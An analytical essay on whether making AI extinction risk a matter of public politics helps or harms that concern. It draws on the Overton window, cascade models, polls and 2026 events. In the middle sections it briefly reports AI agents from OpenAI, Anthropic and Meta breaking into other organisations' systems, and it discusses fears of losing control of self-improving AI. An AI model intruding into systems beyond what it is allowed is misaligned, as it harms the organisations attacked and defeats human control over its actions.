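# Moving the Overton Window on AI Extinction Risk: Whether Political Debate Helps or Harms the Cause

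## The Overton window and the argument over raising AI extinction risk

The Overton window is the range of policies a politician can support at a given time without seeming too extreme to hold office. The term comes from American state politics in the 1990s. People worried about extinction risk from artificial intelligence (AI) now use it when they argue about whether to make that risk a subject of ordinary politics. By extinction risk they mean the chance that advanced AI kills everyone or permanently ends human control of the future. Supporters of open debate expect familiarity to make the concern respectable and eventually produce laws. Opponents expect debate to tie the concern to a party, an industry or a protest movement, and so discredit it with everyone else. Both sides talk about "moving the window", often without saying what they think moves it.

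### Overton's model

Joseph Overton was senior vice president of the Mackinac Center for Public Policy, a free-market think tank in Midland, Michigan. In the mid-1990s, prospective donors asked him why they should fund a think tank, which cannot pass laws, instead of the campaigns of politicians, who can. According to the Mackinac Center's own history of the idea, he answered that politicians can act only within a narrow range of policies, which he called "the window of political possibilities", and that a think tank can help change that range. Overton died in a plane crash in 2003, and his colleagues renamed the window after him.

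Russell (2006), who wrote the center's earliest essay on the subject for a general audience, asks the reader to picture a yardstick standing on end. The most extreme policies on a single issue sit at the two ends, with every gradation in between, and only one stretch of the stick, the window, is politically possible at any one time. Joseph Lehman, the center's president, says in The Daily Wire's *The Overton Window* that the window's edges lie where a vote starts to endanger a lawmaker's re-election. Overton, a libertarian, ordered policies by how much government they involve. Tax rates are easy to order because they run from zero to 100 per cent, and ordering them implies nothing about which rate is best. Lehman says that locating the window's edges is a judgement call, and he concedes that the model gives a slight appearance of precision to what might otherwise look like guesswork.

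Overton's usual example was schooling in Michigan. In the 1980s, a politician could propose small changes to the state's home-schooling rules but could not seriously consider charter schools, which are publicly funded but run independently. As citizens heard about such schools elsewhere, candidates became able to support them without losing elections. The other edge of the window also moved, and it became unwise to propose new restrictions on home schooling. The center campaigned for this outcome and presents it as its own success, so the example is more useful as an illustration of the model than as evidence that a think tank can move the window.

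The Mackinac Center describes politicians as "more followers than they are leaders" in moving the Overton window. A politician can shift the window by endorsing a policy outside it, but this is rare, and most movement comes from slow change in a society's values. Events can move it faster. Lehman's example is the COVID-19 pandemic, when the public accepted within weeks closures and travel bans that it would not have tolerated before. In TribTown's *A political strategy that works*, a columnist from Overton's early circle recalls that Overton concluded that meeting politicians was a waste of time and that it was better to meet donors and voters.

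In a popular version of the idea, an advocate demands something outrageous so that a lesser demand looks moderate. Lehman rejects this reading in WNYC Studios' *How Fringe Ideas Become Policy*, saying that the window is a model of how ideas and policies change, not a negotiating technique. The claim that politicians follow public opinion also has critics. The Christian Science Monitor's *How Trump and Sanders broke the Overton window* quotes the National Review writer David French, who thought that Donald Trump had "smashed" the window on key issues. If French was right, a leader with a large enough personal following can move the window, which the model treats as an exception. That possibility matters more for AI than for taxes or schools, because many voters have no settled view of AI for a leader to contradict.

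### What a senator's speech can show

On 2 December 2026 Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, told the Senate that AI was a national emergency. He asked for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, or AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task. His prepared remarks cited warnings of human extinction from the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio (Curi, 2026, *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency*). On Overton's model, Sanders was more likely responding to a window that had already moved than trying to move it.

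His own argument fits that explanation, since in telling his colleagues to start listening to the public he is claiming to follow public opinion. The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI to Be a “National Emergency”* quotes him citing polls in which 70 per cent of Americans oppose AI data centres in their communities and 81 per cent believe that Congress does too little to regulate AI. He also pointed to the previous month's midterm elections, in which voters passed 46 of 47 measures to restrict data centres (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*).

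The record before December is more mixed. Curi notes that Sanders championed a moratorium on data centres well before opposition to them became a potent electoral issue. In an earlier newspaper article, *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*, Sanders complained that AI was getting "far too little discussion" in Congress, the media and the general population, which suggests he thought the public needed to catch up with him. The figures he quoted in December on data centres and regulation do not concern superintelligence. He was using a shift in the window on one policy as a reason to try another, further along the yardstick. The speech cannot establish whether his colleagues can safely follow. Better evidence would come from other politicians who adopt the proposal and keep their seats. Curi names Abdul El-Sayed as one to watch. Michigan elected him to the Senate in November,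 and he has backed similar proposals.

### Acceptability, agreement, salience and policy

"Moving the window" runs together four changes that need not happen at the same time, or at all.

A view is acceptable if a person can voice or support it in public without suffering for it. Normalisation is the process by which a view that was risky to voice becomes ordinary to voice. In early 2023 *The Overton Window widens*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, collected examples of the subject in the mainstream press. A reader added some statements by American politicians, but was not really aware of any US policymakers who had discussed existential risk from AI. In September 2026, Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026) reported that growing numbers of lawmakers were calling for rules after two researchers at the AI company Anthropic warned of human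 extinction. A lawmaker can join that call without believing the warning, as long as responding to it no longer looks foolish.

Agreement, the share of people who hold the view, depends heavily on the question asked. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73 per cent of Americans concerned about a potential threat to human survival. A few weeks later, an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos survey asked people to rate particular dangers, and only 33 per cent saw a high risk of human extinction, compared with 65 per cent for the elimination of many jobs (reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*). The two results are compatible, since people can be concerned about something they think improbable. But advocates misuse the 73 per cent figure if they quote it as the share of Americans who expect a catastrophe.

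Salience is how much weight an issue has in people's minds when they vote or act. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) includes an interview with Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota. Theusch brought up the film *Terminator* and its murderous robots, and said there was nothing he could really do to control where AI goes, but his biggest concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. A pollster might well count him as worried about both killer robots and job loss, but a candidate who wanted his vote would talk about trucks. The pattern seems to have been similar across the country in November 2026, when data centres decided votes and, in Curi's account, existential risk was still the *next* political fight.

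Sanders's speech had no effect on policy, meaning what the law requires. Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, points out that only the president can formally declare a national emergency. No vote followed the speech, and the bill Sanders wants had not moved since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September. Gioino recalls that in December 2010 Sanders held the Senate floor for more than eight and a half hours to protest a deal on tax cuts. That speech made him a national figure, but the deal became law a week later. The AI bill's prospects may now improve, since Democrats won both chambers in the midterms and Sanders plans to bring it back in January 2027.

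The gaps between these four can be wide. In the October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, which the Los Angeles Times reported, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control. No federal ban on superintelligence followed. President Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax". His disapproval rating on AI stood at 67 per cent, so the position may be losing him support, but he can still hold it in office. Both edges of the window moved in the case of Michigan's schools. On AI, the upper edge has risen far enough for a senator to demand a ban, but the lower edge has hardly shifted, so "widened" describes the change better than "moved".

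### The quiet strategy and the public strategy

For years the people most worried about extinction tried to reach a small number of others, working through experts and private access to officials. Followers of this quiet strategy do technical research, advise governments and AI companies, and help sympathetic colleagues get jobs where decisions are made. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, written while he worked at OpenAI, Ngo (2024) observes that the field concentrates on elites more than most advocacy groups do. He attributes this partly to the field's youth, the abstractness of the risk and the habits of the field's founders. Many in the field also believed that the rest of the world would act too late, which made a plan run by a few competent people look attractive.

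Some people also feared seeming strange. *The Overton Window widens* begins with people who were nervous about saying that AI might overpower humanity, because the belief was weird and others might not take them seriously. They had a practical reason to worry, since an adviser whom officials dismiss as a crank loses access on every other subject too. Before 2023 it was also hard to say what the public should demand. One reader of the post wondered whether people would soon panic as they had over COVID-19. Someone replied that governments could at least use measures such as masks and vaccines in the pandemic, but that it was unclear what they could do about a machine as capable as a human.

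The public strategy works through voters, the media and open advocacy. Another reader of the same post, who had co-written one of the press articles it listed, supported this strategy by noting that Stephen Hawking, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Elon Musk had spoken out for close to a decade without changing the common understanding. Anyone who hoped for international coordination therefore needed the message to spread much faster. Overton's model also supports this strategy, because if officials follow their voters, a sympathetic official can do little when those voters have never heard of the problem.

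Ngo adds that outsiders deciding whether to trust a group cannot inspect its motives, so they judge it by whether its actions increase its power. They push back when it seems to be gaining too much. His examples of backlash that had already occurred include criticism of billionaire funding and conspiratorial journalism about the field. He argues that informing the public looks much less like a grab for control. So the quiet strategy has risks too, because secrecy can damage a group's reputation.

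In practice, campaigners mix these strategies. The campaign group ControlAI, for example, explicitly warns legislators about extinction in private meetings. Public campaigners also differ over what to say. Some tell voters or politicians explicitly about extinction risk and ask for policies aimed at it. Others campaign on policies that people want for other reasons, such as jobs or electricity bills, hoping to advance the concern about extinction as well. Some texts combine the two approaches. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, quotes Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez on "the existential harm AI poses to our society". A voter angry about a local building site and a voter afraid of human extinction can each see their own concern in that phrase.

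### What the case for public debate has to show

The argument for going public has three steps. Public discussion makes concern about AI extinction risk acceptable. That acceptability leads to law, presumably because more people come to agree with the concern and consider it important. The law then lowers the risk by more than the side effects of the discussion raise it. The argument fails if any step fails, and success at the first step, which is the easiest to observe, does not guarantee the others.

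Let *p* be the amount by which public debate raises the chance of an effective law, *b* the amount by which that law would reduce extinction risk, and *s* the increase in risk from side effects. Leaving aside any other benefit, debate helps only if *p* × *b* is greater than *s*. The side effects are not multiplied by *p* because they can occur whether or not the law passes. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk is 10 per cent, that the law would halve it, and that debate makes the law 10 percentage points more likely. The expected reduction in risk is then a tenth of five percentage points, or half a percentage point. If side effects add more than that, debate increases the risk overall.

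The term *p* measures only the difference that debate makes, so the campaigners deserve little credit if a large cyberattack would have moved the window anyway, as the pandemic did. But public pressure might also make companies more careful without any law, a gain the formula omits.

Three side effects come up repeatedly: the cause can become tied to the AI industry, to a party or to a protest movement. Several of the people Sanders quotes on the danger run or work for AI companies, and listeners may suspect that they want rules that keep out competitors. In the ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, 40 per cent of Democrats saw a high risk of extinction, against 24 per cent of Republicans. A later reader of Ngo's essay argues that under the American electoral system, any issue that gains prominence will divide opinion by party, so advocates must trade off prominence against polarisation. Outsiders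 may also hold a protest movement's conduct against moderate advocates, and the policy writer Anton Leicht has argued against building such a movement.

All of this assumes that the risk is real enough for *b* to matter. For people who doubt it, normalising the concern is itself a harm. The window reflects what a society believes, and the Mackinac Center accepts that falsehoods can shift it as easily as facts. Its examples are the underestimate of costs that probably helped to create Medicare, the American health programme for older people, and the belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Some readers of the 2023 post already regretted the change it welcomed. One thought that people overrate bad news, that research on making AI safe was going well, and that the public would become more pessimistic than the facts warranted. Sanders responded to doubt in his December speech by saying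 that the fears might be misplaced but he would "rather be safe than sorry". Another reader of the post had questioned whether stopping was safe. They imagined bans on openly available models and on OpenAI's competitors, compared the outcome to the fate of nuclear power, and asked whether China or a wartime military project would then build the technology anyway.

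## How public warnings make a fringe concern acceptable to voice

The case for public debate begins with the claim that each person who voices a fear of AI makes it easier for the next person. Long before anyone applied this idea to AI, economists and sociologists explained how this can happen. Their account starts with people who hold a view but keep quiet about it.

### Hidden views and thresholds

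The economist Timur Kuran calls misrepresenting one's views in public because of social pressure "preference falsification". He developed the idea partly to explain why the fall of Eastern Europe's communist governments in 1989 surprised almost everyone. Many citizens disliked their governments, but other people seemed loyal, so they kept quiet or applauded, which made the public seem even more loyal. Once early protesters had escaped punishment, others revealed what they had thought for years.

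People seem to conceal their views about AI in a similar way. The blogger thezvi, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, describes interviews about extinction risk that Palisade Research, a non-profit, recorded with current and former employees of AI companies. He writes that such interviews tend to come from former employees because workplace culture discourages current ones from discussing the subject and some lack permission. Advocates also hide their views. *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, a page that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by the AI risk researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, criticises people who fear superintelligence but talk in public about lost jobs or the water that data centres use. On Kuran's account, each person who hides the fear leaves others with less evidence that it is shared.

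In 1978, the sociologist Mark Granovetter proposed a model in which each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. His example was a crowd that might riot, but the model applies equally well to people who might voice an embarrassing opinion. Suppose 100 people have thresholds from 0 to 99, with one person at each number. The person with threshold 0 speaks first, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to speak. Two people have then spoken, so the person with threshold 2 does too, and so on until all 100 have spoken.

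Suppose the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, and everyone else stayed the same. The person with threshold 0 would still speak, but nobody would follow, because everyone else would be waiting for at least two speakers. The average threshold would rise only from 49.5 to 49.51, so a pollster who questioned both crowds would find them almost identical. An onlooker would think the first crowd was alarmed and the second was calm, with one eccentric in it.

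Either of two small changes would get the stalled crowd speaking. The lone speaker could recruit an ally beforehand, so that two people speak at once and the rest follow. Or some event could lower everyone's threshold by one, so that one speaker is enough. The same warning can therefore fail one year and succeed the next.

The model assumes that everyone can see everyone else and that all speakers carry equal weight. In practice, a senator may care more about one senior scientist than about a thousand strangers, and a social media platform's software determines which speakers most people see. Nobody can measure thresholds in advance either, so the model is better at explaining why cascades surprise people than at predicting the next one, and is easy to fit to almost any outcome afterwards.

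### Three years of warnings

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Thousands of people signed it, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. In May Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak freely about the danger. Later that month the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, released a one-sentence statement calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Once the heads of the leading companies had signed, it became hard to dismiss the fear as a crank's opinion, but few politicians took up the issue.

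The next prominent warnings came from people leaving those companies. Lichtenberg (2026) compares several of them in the Fortune article *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, writing that its safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, left the same month. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic's safeguards team, warning that "the world is in peril". Each departure made news in the industry, but none set off a comparable reaction in Congress.

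By spring 2026 some advocates were trying to convince ordinary people that superintelligence could end civilisation, partly through sponsored social media (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Jeffrey Ladish, the founder of Palisade Research, had appeared in a viral video with Bernie Sanders and in the trailer for the documentary *The AI Doc*, which had 5.8 million views on YouTube.

On 21 July OpenAI announced that its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instruction, had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A week later employees of the leading American AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the government to support ways of "deliberately pacing" AI development. Lichtenberg counts more than 1,100 signatories, including co-founders of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist, while Sanger and Volz, in *As fears of AI catastrophe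 magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*, put the number above 1,300. A joint letter is one way around Granovetter's problem, because nobody has to speak first and alone. It also complicates any account that credits a single later resignation with breaking the silence inside the companies, since many of their staff had already asked in public for a slower pace.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

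On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic after about four months. He wrote on X that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems behave as their developers intend, publicly agreed. He put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent and said that Anthropic had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligence. Two more of the company's safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also supported Coxon's account.

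Hubinger, Marks and Benton fit the threshold model better than Coxon does. Coxon had already given up his job at Anthropic, so he had less to lose there by speaking. The other three still worked there and spoke once he had.

Lichtenberg reports 6.1 million views for Leike's post, about one million for Sharma's in its first 48 hours, and more than 100 million for Coxon's within days. Fortune discloses that its journalists used generative AI as a research tool for the article and that an editor verified the facts, so the figures are worth checking against other sources. Two other articles support Coxon's figure. Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It’s Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC*, a newsletter article from the same week, also gives more than 100 million, reached in a day, and Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* later reported more than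 170 million. Leike's figure is less certain, because Lichtenberg does not say where it comes from or when it was recorded, but the true number would have to be sixteen times higher to match Coxon's 100 million.

A view on X means only that the post appeared on a screen, not that anybody read it or agreed with it. The messages also differed more than Lichtenberg suggests when he calls Leike's post "nearly identical" to Coxon's. In the line he quotes, Leike complains about one company's priorities. Coxon said that his colleagues expected they might kill everyone, and he gave a date. The bluntness of the message may explain some of the difference in reach, and that would matter to campaigners deciding what to say.

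### The first reaction in Congress

Within three days, dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action, according to Solender's Axios report *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026). Most were Democrats. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, asked for a special session on AI, and Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposed a bipartisan select committee. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican whose committee oversees the Commerce Department, called the risk "scary as hell". The Korea Times reported in *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026) that the reaction was broader than the response to earlier statements by AI company staff and included lawmakers who rarely engage forcefully with the subject.

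The reaction seems to have come both from members who were already worried and from members who had not thought about the issue before. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, had been worried since reading Yudkowsky and Soares's book, according to thezvi, and was ready when the news came. Others seem to have been new to the subject. Soares told the magazine site Intelligencer that he used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention. That September, a meeting he had planned with one representative grew until about six had come through the room, asking how much time was left and what to do. He thought they were asking those questions for the first time. If he was right, they had never formed a preference to falsify, and were taking their cue from colleagues, constituents and the news.

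One of Solender's interviews suggests a change in what people felt able to say. A senior Democrat on a House committee thought Coxon was wrong and said that people who bring "extreme predictions like that" usually damage their own credibility, but would say so only anonymously. Politicians ask for anonymity for many reasons, and this one also admitted not wanting to spend staff time on AI. Even so, three years earlier, the people who worried about how they would sound were those who believed in the risk.

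The concern about losing control of AI spread further than the word "extinction". A Senate subcommittee later held a hearing on rogue AI agents, with witnesses from organisations that test AI systems. One sympathetic observer, whose account thezvi reproduces, was delighted by how well senators of both parties understood recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. According to the observer, the senators feared that such systems would become much harder to control and might cost lives, but did not necessarily go as far as talking about extinction. Incidents that had already happened were enough to justify the narrower concern.

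Hardly any action followed in the short term. The House had only four more days in session before Election Day, and Solender found no sign that its Republican leaders considered the matter urgent. Many Democrats talked about what they would do in 2027 if they won a majority. Sanger and Volz, writing after the first week, found "almost no substantive response" in Washington.

### Warnings from the heads of companies

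Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, four days after Coxon's post. He proposed that AI companies admit independent evaluators and coordinate on slowing down, and that governments eventually coordinate on a slowdown internationally. Musk replied that "Dario is right". According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. Alberto thinks Amodei's essay was well received partly because Coxon and others had "paved the way".

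Amodei had been issuing warnings all year. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity* (Kahn, 2026) covered his January essay. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to a tree in *The Lord of the Rings* that takes a day to say hello. Because he ran the same company throughout, these essays allow a rough test of whether a speaker's standing explains the response. His rivals endorsed a slowdown in September, after the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's post. The comparison is imperfect, since his September essay was much shorter than January's and made a specific request that rivals could accept.

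On 30 November Amodei published a sequel, and accounts of it diverged. Common Dreams (2026), a progressive news site, reported that Anthropic was "halting development" of its most powerful models because it feared that people might be unable to control them. Amodei described a smaller step in his own post on X, reproduced in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), writing that "we've delayed pretraining of our next model by at least six weeks". The start of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge quantities of data, moved from November to January, and Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Amodei denied that any safety or security incident had prompted the change. In the essay, as quoted in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both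 infeasible and undesirable".

UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that Anthropic also suspended the general release of new frontier models and will now wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help create later ones. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, of 60 to 90 days. The postponement has a planned end, though Anthropic says it may extend it, so "halt" is the wrong word. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter article, adds that nobody outside the company can check the original start date or the new one. It says that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its October share prospectus. The author believes that something did change, because a false statement in the prospectus would carry legal risk. An advocate who tells a senator that Anthropic has stopped because it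 fears losing control will have to retract the claim when training begins.

In November Alexander Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, had also warned that humanity could lose control of self-improving AI. This was more surprising, since Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had argued against a broad slowdown. Will Fithian, a Berkeley statistician quoted by Common Dreams, noticed that Wang did not say that Meta would slow down or that the government should intervene. What people could say had changed enough by then for an executive at a leading AI company to talk about losing control of AI, but he could do so without committing his employer to anything. Advocates who count such statements as progress should also record what each speaker agreed to do.

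### How much of it was organised

Critics soon questioned whether Coxon had acted alone. *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026), published by the conservative outlet Townhall, pointed to an exclusive feature in the Wall Street Journal and staff from three AI policy groups who reposted him within 15 minutes. It also reported that in 2022 he had received a $20,000 scholarship from Good Ventures, a foundation of Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz funds work on AI risk and has invested in Anthropic.

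Later in September, Pirate Wires, a publication about technology and politics, reported that the communications firm DEY. had been working with Coxon as his post spread. It cited two unnamed people with direct knowledge of the arrangement and a 9 September email in which the firm tried to book him for an interview. The firm represents Yudkowsky and works with the institute that Soares heads. RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026) contrasted this with an interview Coxon gave the same day to Bret Baier of Fox News. Coxon answered "Not at all" when Baier asked whether he had worked with any third parties on his "whistleblowing and coming out".

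Coxon gave the Washington Post a narrower denial, saying that he had not worked with any organisation to promote the announcement *before* posting it. He acknowledged gathering about ten people in a group chat to help spread it. The Post wrote that accusers on the right who called him a plant had "little evidence". Althouse (2026), in *I’m real and these are my real beliefs*, read that phrase as a grudging admission that they had some. The email was sent after the resignation, so it does not contradict what he told the Post, but it is hard to reconcile with "not at all". Neither Coxon nor the firm answered Pirate Wires' questions.

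The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* goes further and alleges a premeditated campaign, tracing shared funders and former employers among the groups behind the summer's events. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most useful ways of doing good, and many of its members worry about AI. Encode AI, one of the two non-profits that supported the July letter, also employs one of the first people to repost Coxon. These connections show that an organised network existed and was ready to act, but not that it produced the public response. The network also did not direct OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face.

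Obsolete argues that no artificial campaign can produce 100 million views in a day, because if one could, the AI industry would have a better image. The industry's allies have tried. An influencer agency working for Build American AI, a group linked to an industry-funded political committee, offered $5,000 for a single TikTok video about the threat from China. Obsolete's argument is a good one against the idea that organisers manufactured the whole response, but they could still have started a reaction that was mostly spontaneous. In Granovetter's stalled crowd, one recruited ally is enough to bring in 98 others who have never heard of the arrangement, and Coxon had about ten such allies.

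The practical danger for advocates is the denial. Asianet Newsable notes that the Pirate Wires report did not challenge what Coxon said about AI, but gave opponents a reason to discuss his honesty instead. Coxon could have said on 9 September, with little apparent harm, that a few friends and a publicist were helping him.

### What else had changed by September

Sharma's resignation is the closest thing to a control case. He left the same company seven months before Coxon, also with an alarming message, and reached roughly a hundredth as many people. But a lot happened in those seven months, and any of it could account for some of the difference.

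The credibility of the person who resigned is probably the weakest explanation. Hinton had a far more distinguished career than Coxon, and Sutskever had been OpenAI's chief scientist. Coxon did give up Anthropic shares he had not yet earned, which made his sincerity harder to doubt, although he kept his OpenAI shares. But senior colleagues who were still in their jobs promptly and publicly confirmed what he said, and Lichtenberg does not record this happening after the earlier resignations.

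The security incidents have a stronger claim, because they produced results before Coxon spoke. The Stanford Review notes that Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced a bill on 23 July to require a "kill switch" in AI systems, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and cited the attack as his reason. A Republican colleague, Jay Obernolte, brought forward an amended bill of his own the same day. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations, and in August Meta reported a similar case. The Senate majority leader, John Thune, said in late July that he had already been working on AI legislation "for quite a while". In those seven weeks, the incidents prompted action from people who already followed the subject, while members who rarely spoke about AI joined the debate after 8 September. One reading is that the incidents produced the first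 proposals and the resignation made more people willing to talk.

That reading needs caution because Coxon's forecast was not the only AI news that week. OpenAI endorsed mandatory national safety rules on 9 September. On 10 September Anthropic announced that it had stopped attempts to use its models to develop biological weapons, news that The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?* describes as fuel on the fire. An election was also eight weeks away. AP's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that the investigation Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened that week was into the attack on Hugging Face, not Coxon's forecast.

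Several of these explanations depend partly on models becoming more capable. An AI system has to be good at hacking before it can break into another company, and employees who see rapid progress have more reason to resign or sign letters. Alberto also mentions a claimed AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics, as a sign of how far ahead the leading companies were. But capabilities had been rising for years, so they help explain why alarm grew in 2026 but do much less to explain why it jumped in one particular week.

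Lichtenberg favours the explanation that the public was already angry about data centres, and so was ready to believe the worst of the companies that build them. He dates the turn in opinion to February and March 2026. His explanation fits the failure of the 2023 and 2024 warnings, which came before data centres were a political issue. It fits the spring and early summer less well, because the public was already hostile by then, yet neither the influencer campaign nor Amodei's June essay caused a comparable stir. Hostility to data centres may have been necessary, but it does not seem to have been enough.

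Years of advocacy are also a poor explanation for the timing, because advocates were at work before every warning that failed as well as the one that succeeded. Their contribution is easier to see afterwards, when lawmakers suddenly wanted to talk. Soares was in Washington to meet them, and Casar had already read the book. Campaigners can prepare for such a moment even if they can't choose when it comes. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, told AP that Congress never does anything "until we have a holy heck moment".

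In these cases, warnings without incidents achieved little, incidents without a blunt warning moved the specialists, and the two together moved many more people. With so few cases, chance could easily produce the same pattern. The pattern still matters for estimating *p*, the difference that public debate makes to the chance of an effective law. If the change required both the warning and the incidents, an advocate who credits Coxon with all of it will overestimate what the next resignation can do.

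Opinion polls could help to separate these explanations. If people had been hiding their fears, confidential surveys should have found those fears before September and little change afterwards. If Coxon and the coverage persuaded them, private opinion should have jumped. David Shor, a Democratic pollster whom thezvi quotes, found that AI's salience rose as much in one week that autumn as in the whole previous year, though it still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues, level with crime. He also found that 64 per cent of voters thought it very or somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. His figures show that people were paying more attention, but because he gave no earlier figure for the survival question, they cannot show whether people had changed their minds.

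### Why a cascade is not evidence

Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein coined the term "availability cascade" for a chain reaction in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep repeating it. Some people know little about the subject and assume that a claim they hear so often must have some truth to it. Others repeat the claim to win approval or to avoid seeming callous. Kuran and Sunstein called people who try to start these cascades "availability entrepreneurs", whether they are sincere activists or cynics. One of their examples was the alarm in the late 1970s over Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built on a chemical dump. They thought the alarm went beyond the evidence of harm and still led to a costly federal law.

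A large crowd's agreement may rest on very little evidence, as a simple model shows. Suppose that a claim is as likely to be true as false, and that each person privately receives a hint that is right two times out of three. People announce their verdicts one after another, having heard all the earlier ones, and anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced goes with their own hint. If the first two people say "true", the third should say "true" even with a private hint that the claim is false, because two hints outweigh one. The same applies to everyone after that. A thousand people may end up agreeing, but their agreement reflects only the first two hints. Each of those hints doubles the odds that the claim is true, from even to four to one, so the crowd has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong, however large it grows.

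Most people who repeated Coxon's warning on X had no knowledge of their own to add. Hubinger, Marks and Benton did, because they work on the problem. But they were better placed to confirm that people who build AI believe it could kill everyone than to confirm that the belief is correct. A Washington Post editorial, summarised in The Week's *Will AI end humanity?*, argued that those who work most closely with AI have no "special knowledge of what machines that do not yet exist will someday become". That is too dismissive if it means that their evidence counts for nothing, because they see unreleased models and failed safety tests before anyone else does. But it is a fair objection to treating the three colleagues as independent witnesses, since they share an employer and have read much of the same material.

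A cascade does not make a claim more or less likely to be true. Lichtenberg points out that Kuran and Sunstein's mechanism can amplify an accurate warning as easily as a mistaken one. Fewer people were ready to listen to Hinton in 2023, but that did not make his reasons any worse. Dismissal can spread in the same way. On 14 September President Trump called efforts to limit AI a "conspiracy", and supporters who repeat the word because he used it add no more evidence than the strangers who reposted Coxon.

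## What audiences do when they hear about extinction

Nobody controlled which Americans heard Jacob Coxon's warning, so polls cannot isolate its effect. An experimenter can avoid this problem by showing a warning to some people and not to others. Researchers have tested AI warnings this way and with less controlled methods, but they did not all measure the same outcome. This matters because a message can change what people believe without leading them to act.

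### What a warning does to belief

The largest test comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports three online experiments with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses, recording them before collecting the data so that they could not change them to fit the results. One group read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another read five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third read five about AI's benefits. A control group read no headlines. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the New York Times.

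People who read about existential threats then rated AI as more capable of causing them. On a five-point scale, the rating rose by 0.28 points in the February 2024 experiment and by 0.25 in the June 2024 experiment, about as much as if one reader in four had moved up a point and the rest had not moved. When the researchers asked the same question on a ten-point scale, the rating rose by only 0.31 points, about half as much in proportion, and the rise was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for the number of hypotheses tested.

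Reading five headlines therefore had a small effect on belief. Each person took part only once, so the study could not test whether the effect lasted. Participants also came from Prolific, which pays people to complete studies, so they had a reason to read warnings they might otherwise have scrolled past. The researchers gave some of them a petition to sign, but the published analysis is mostly about people's ratings of AI's dangers and benefits, so it provides much more evidence about belief than about action.

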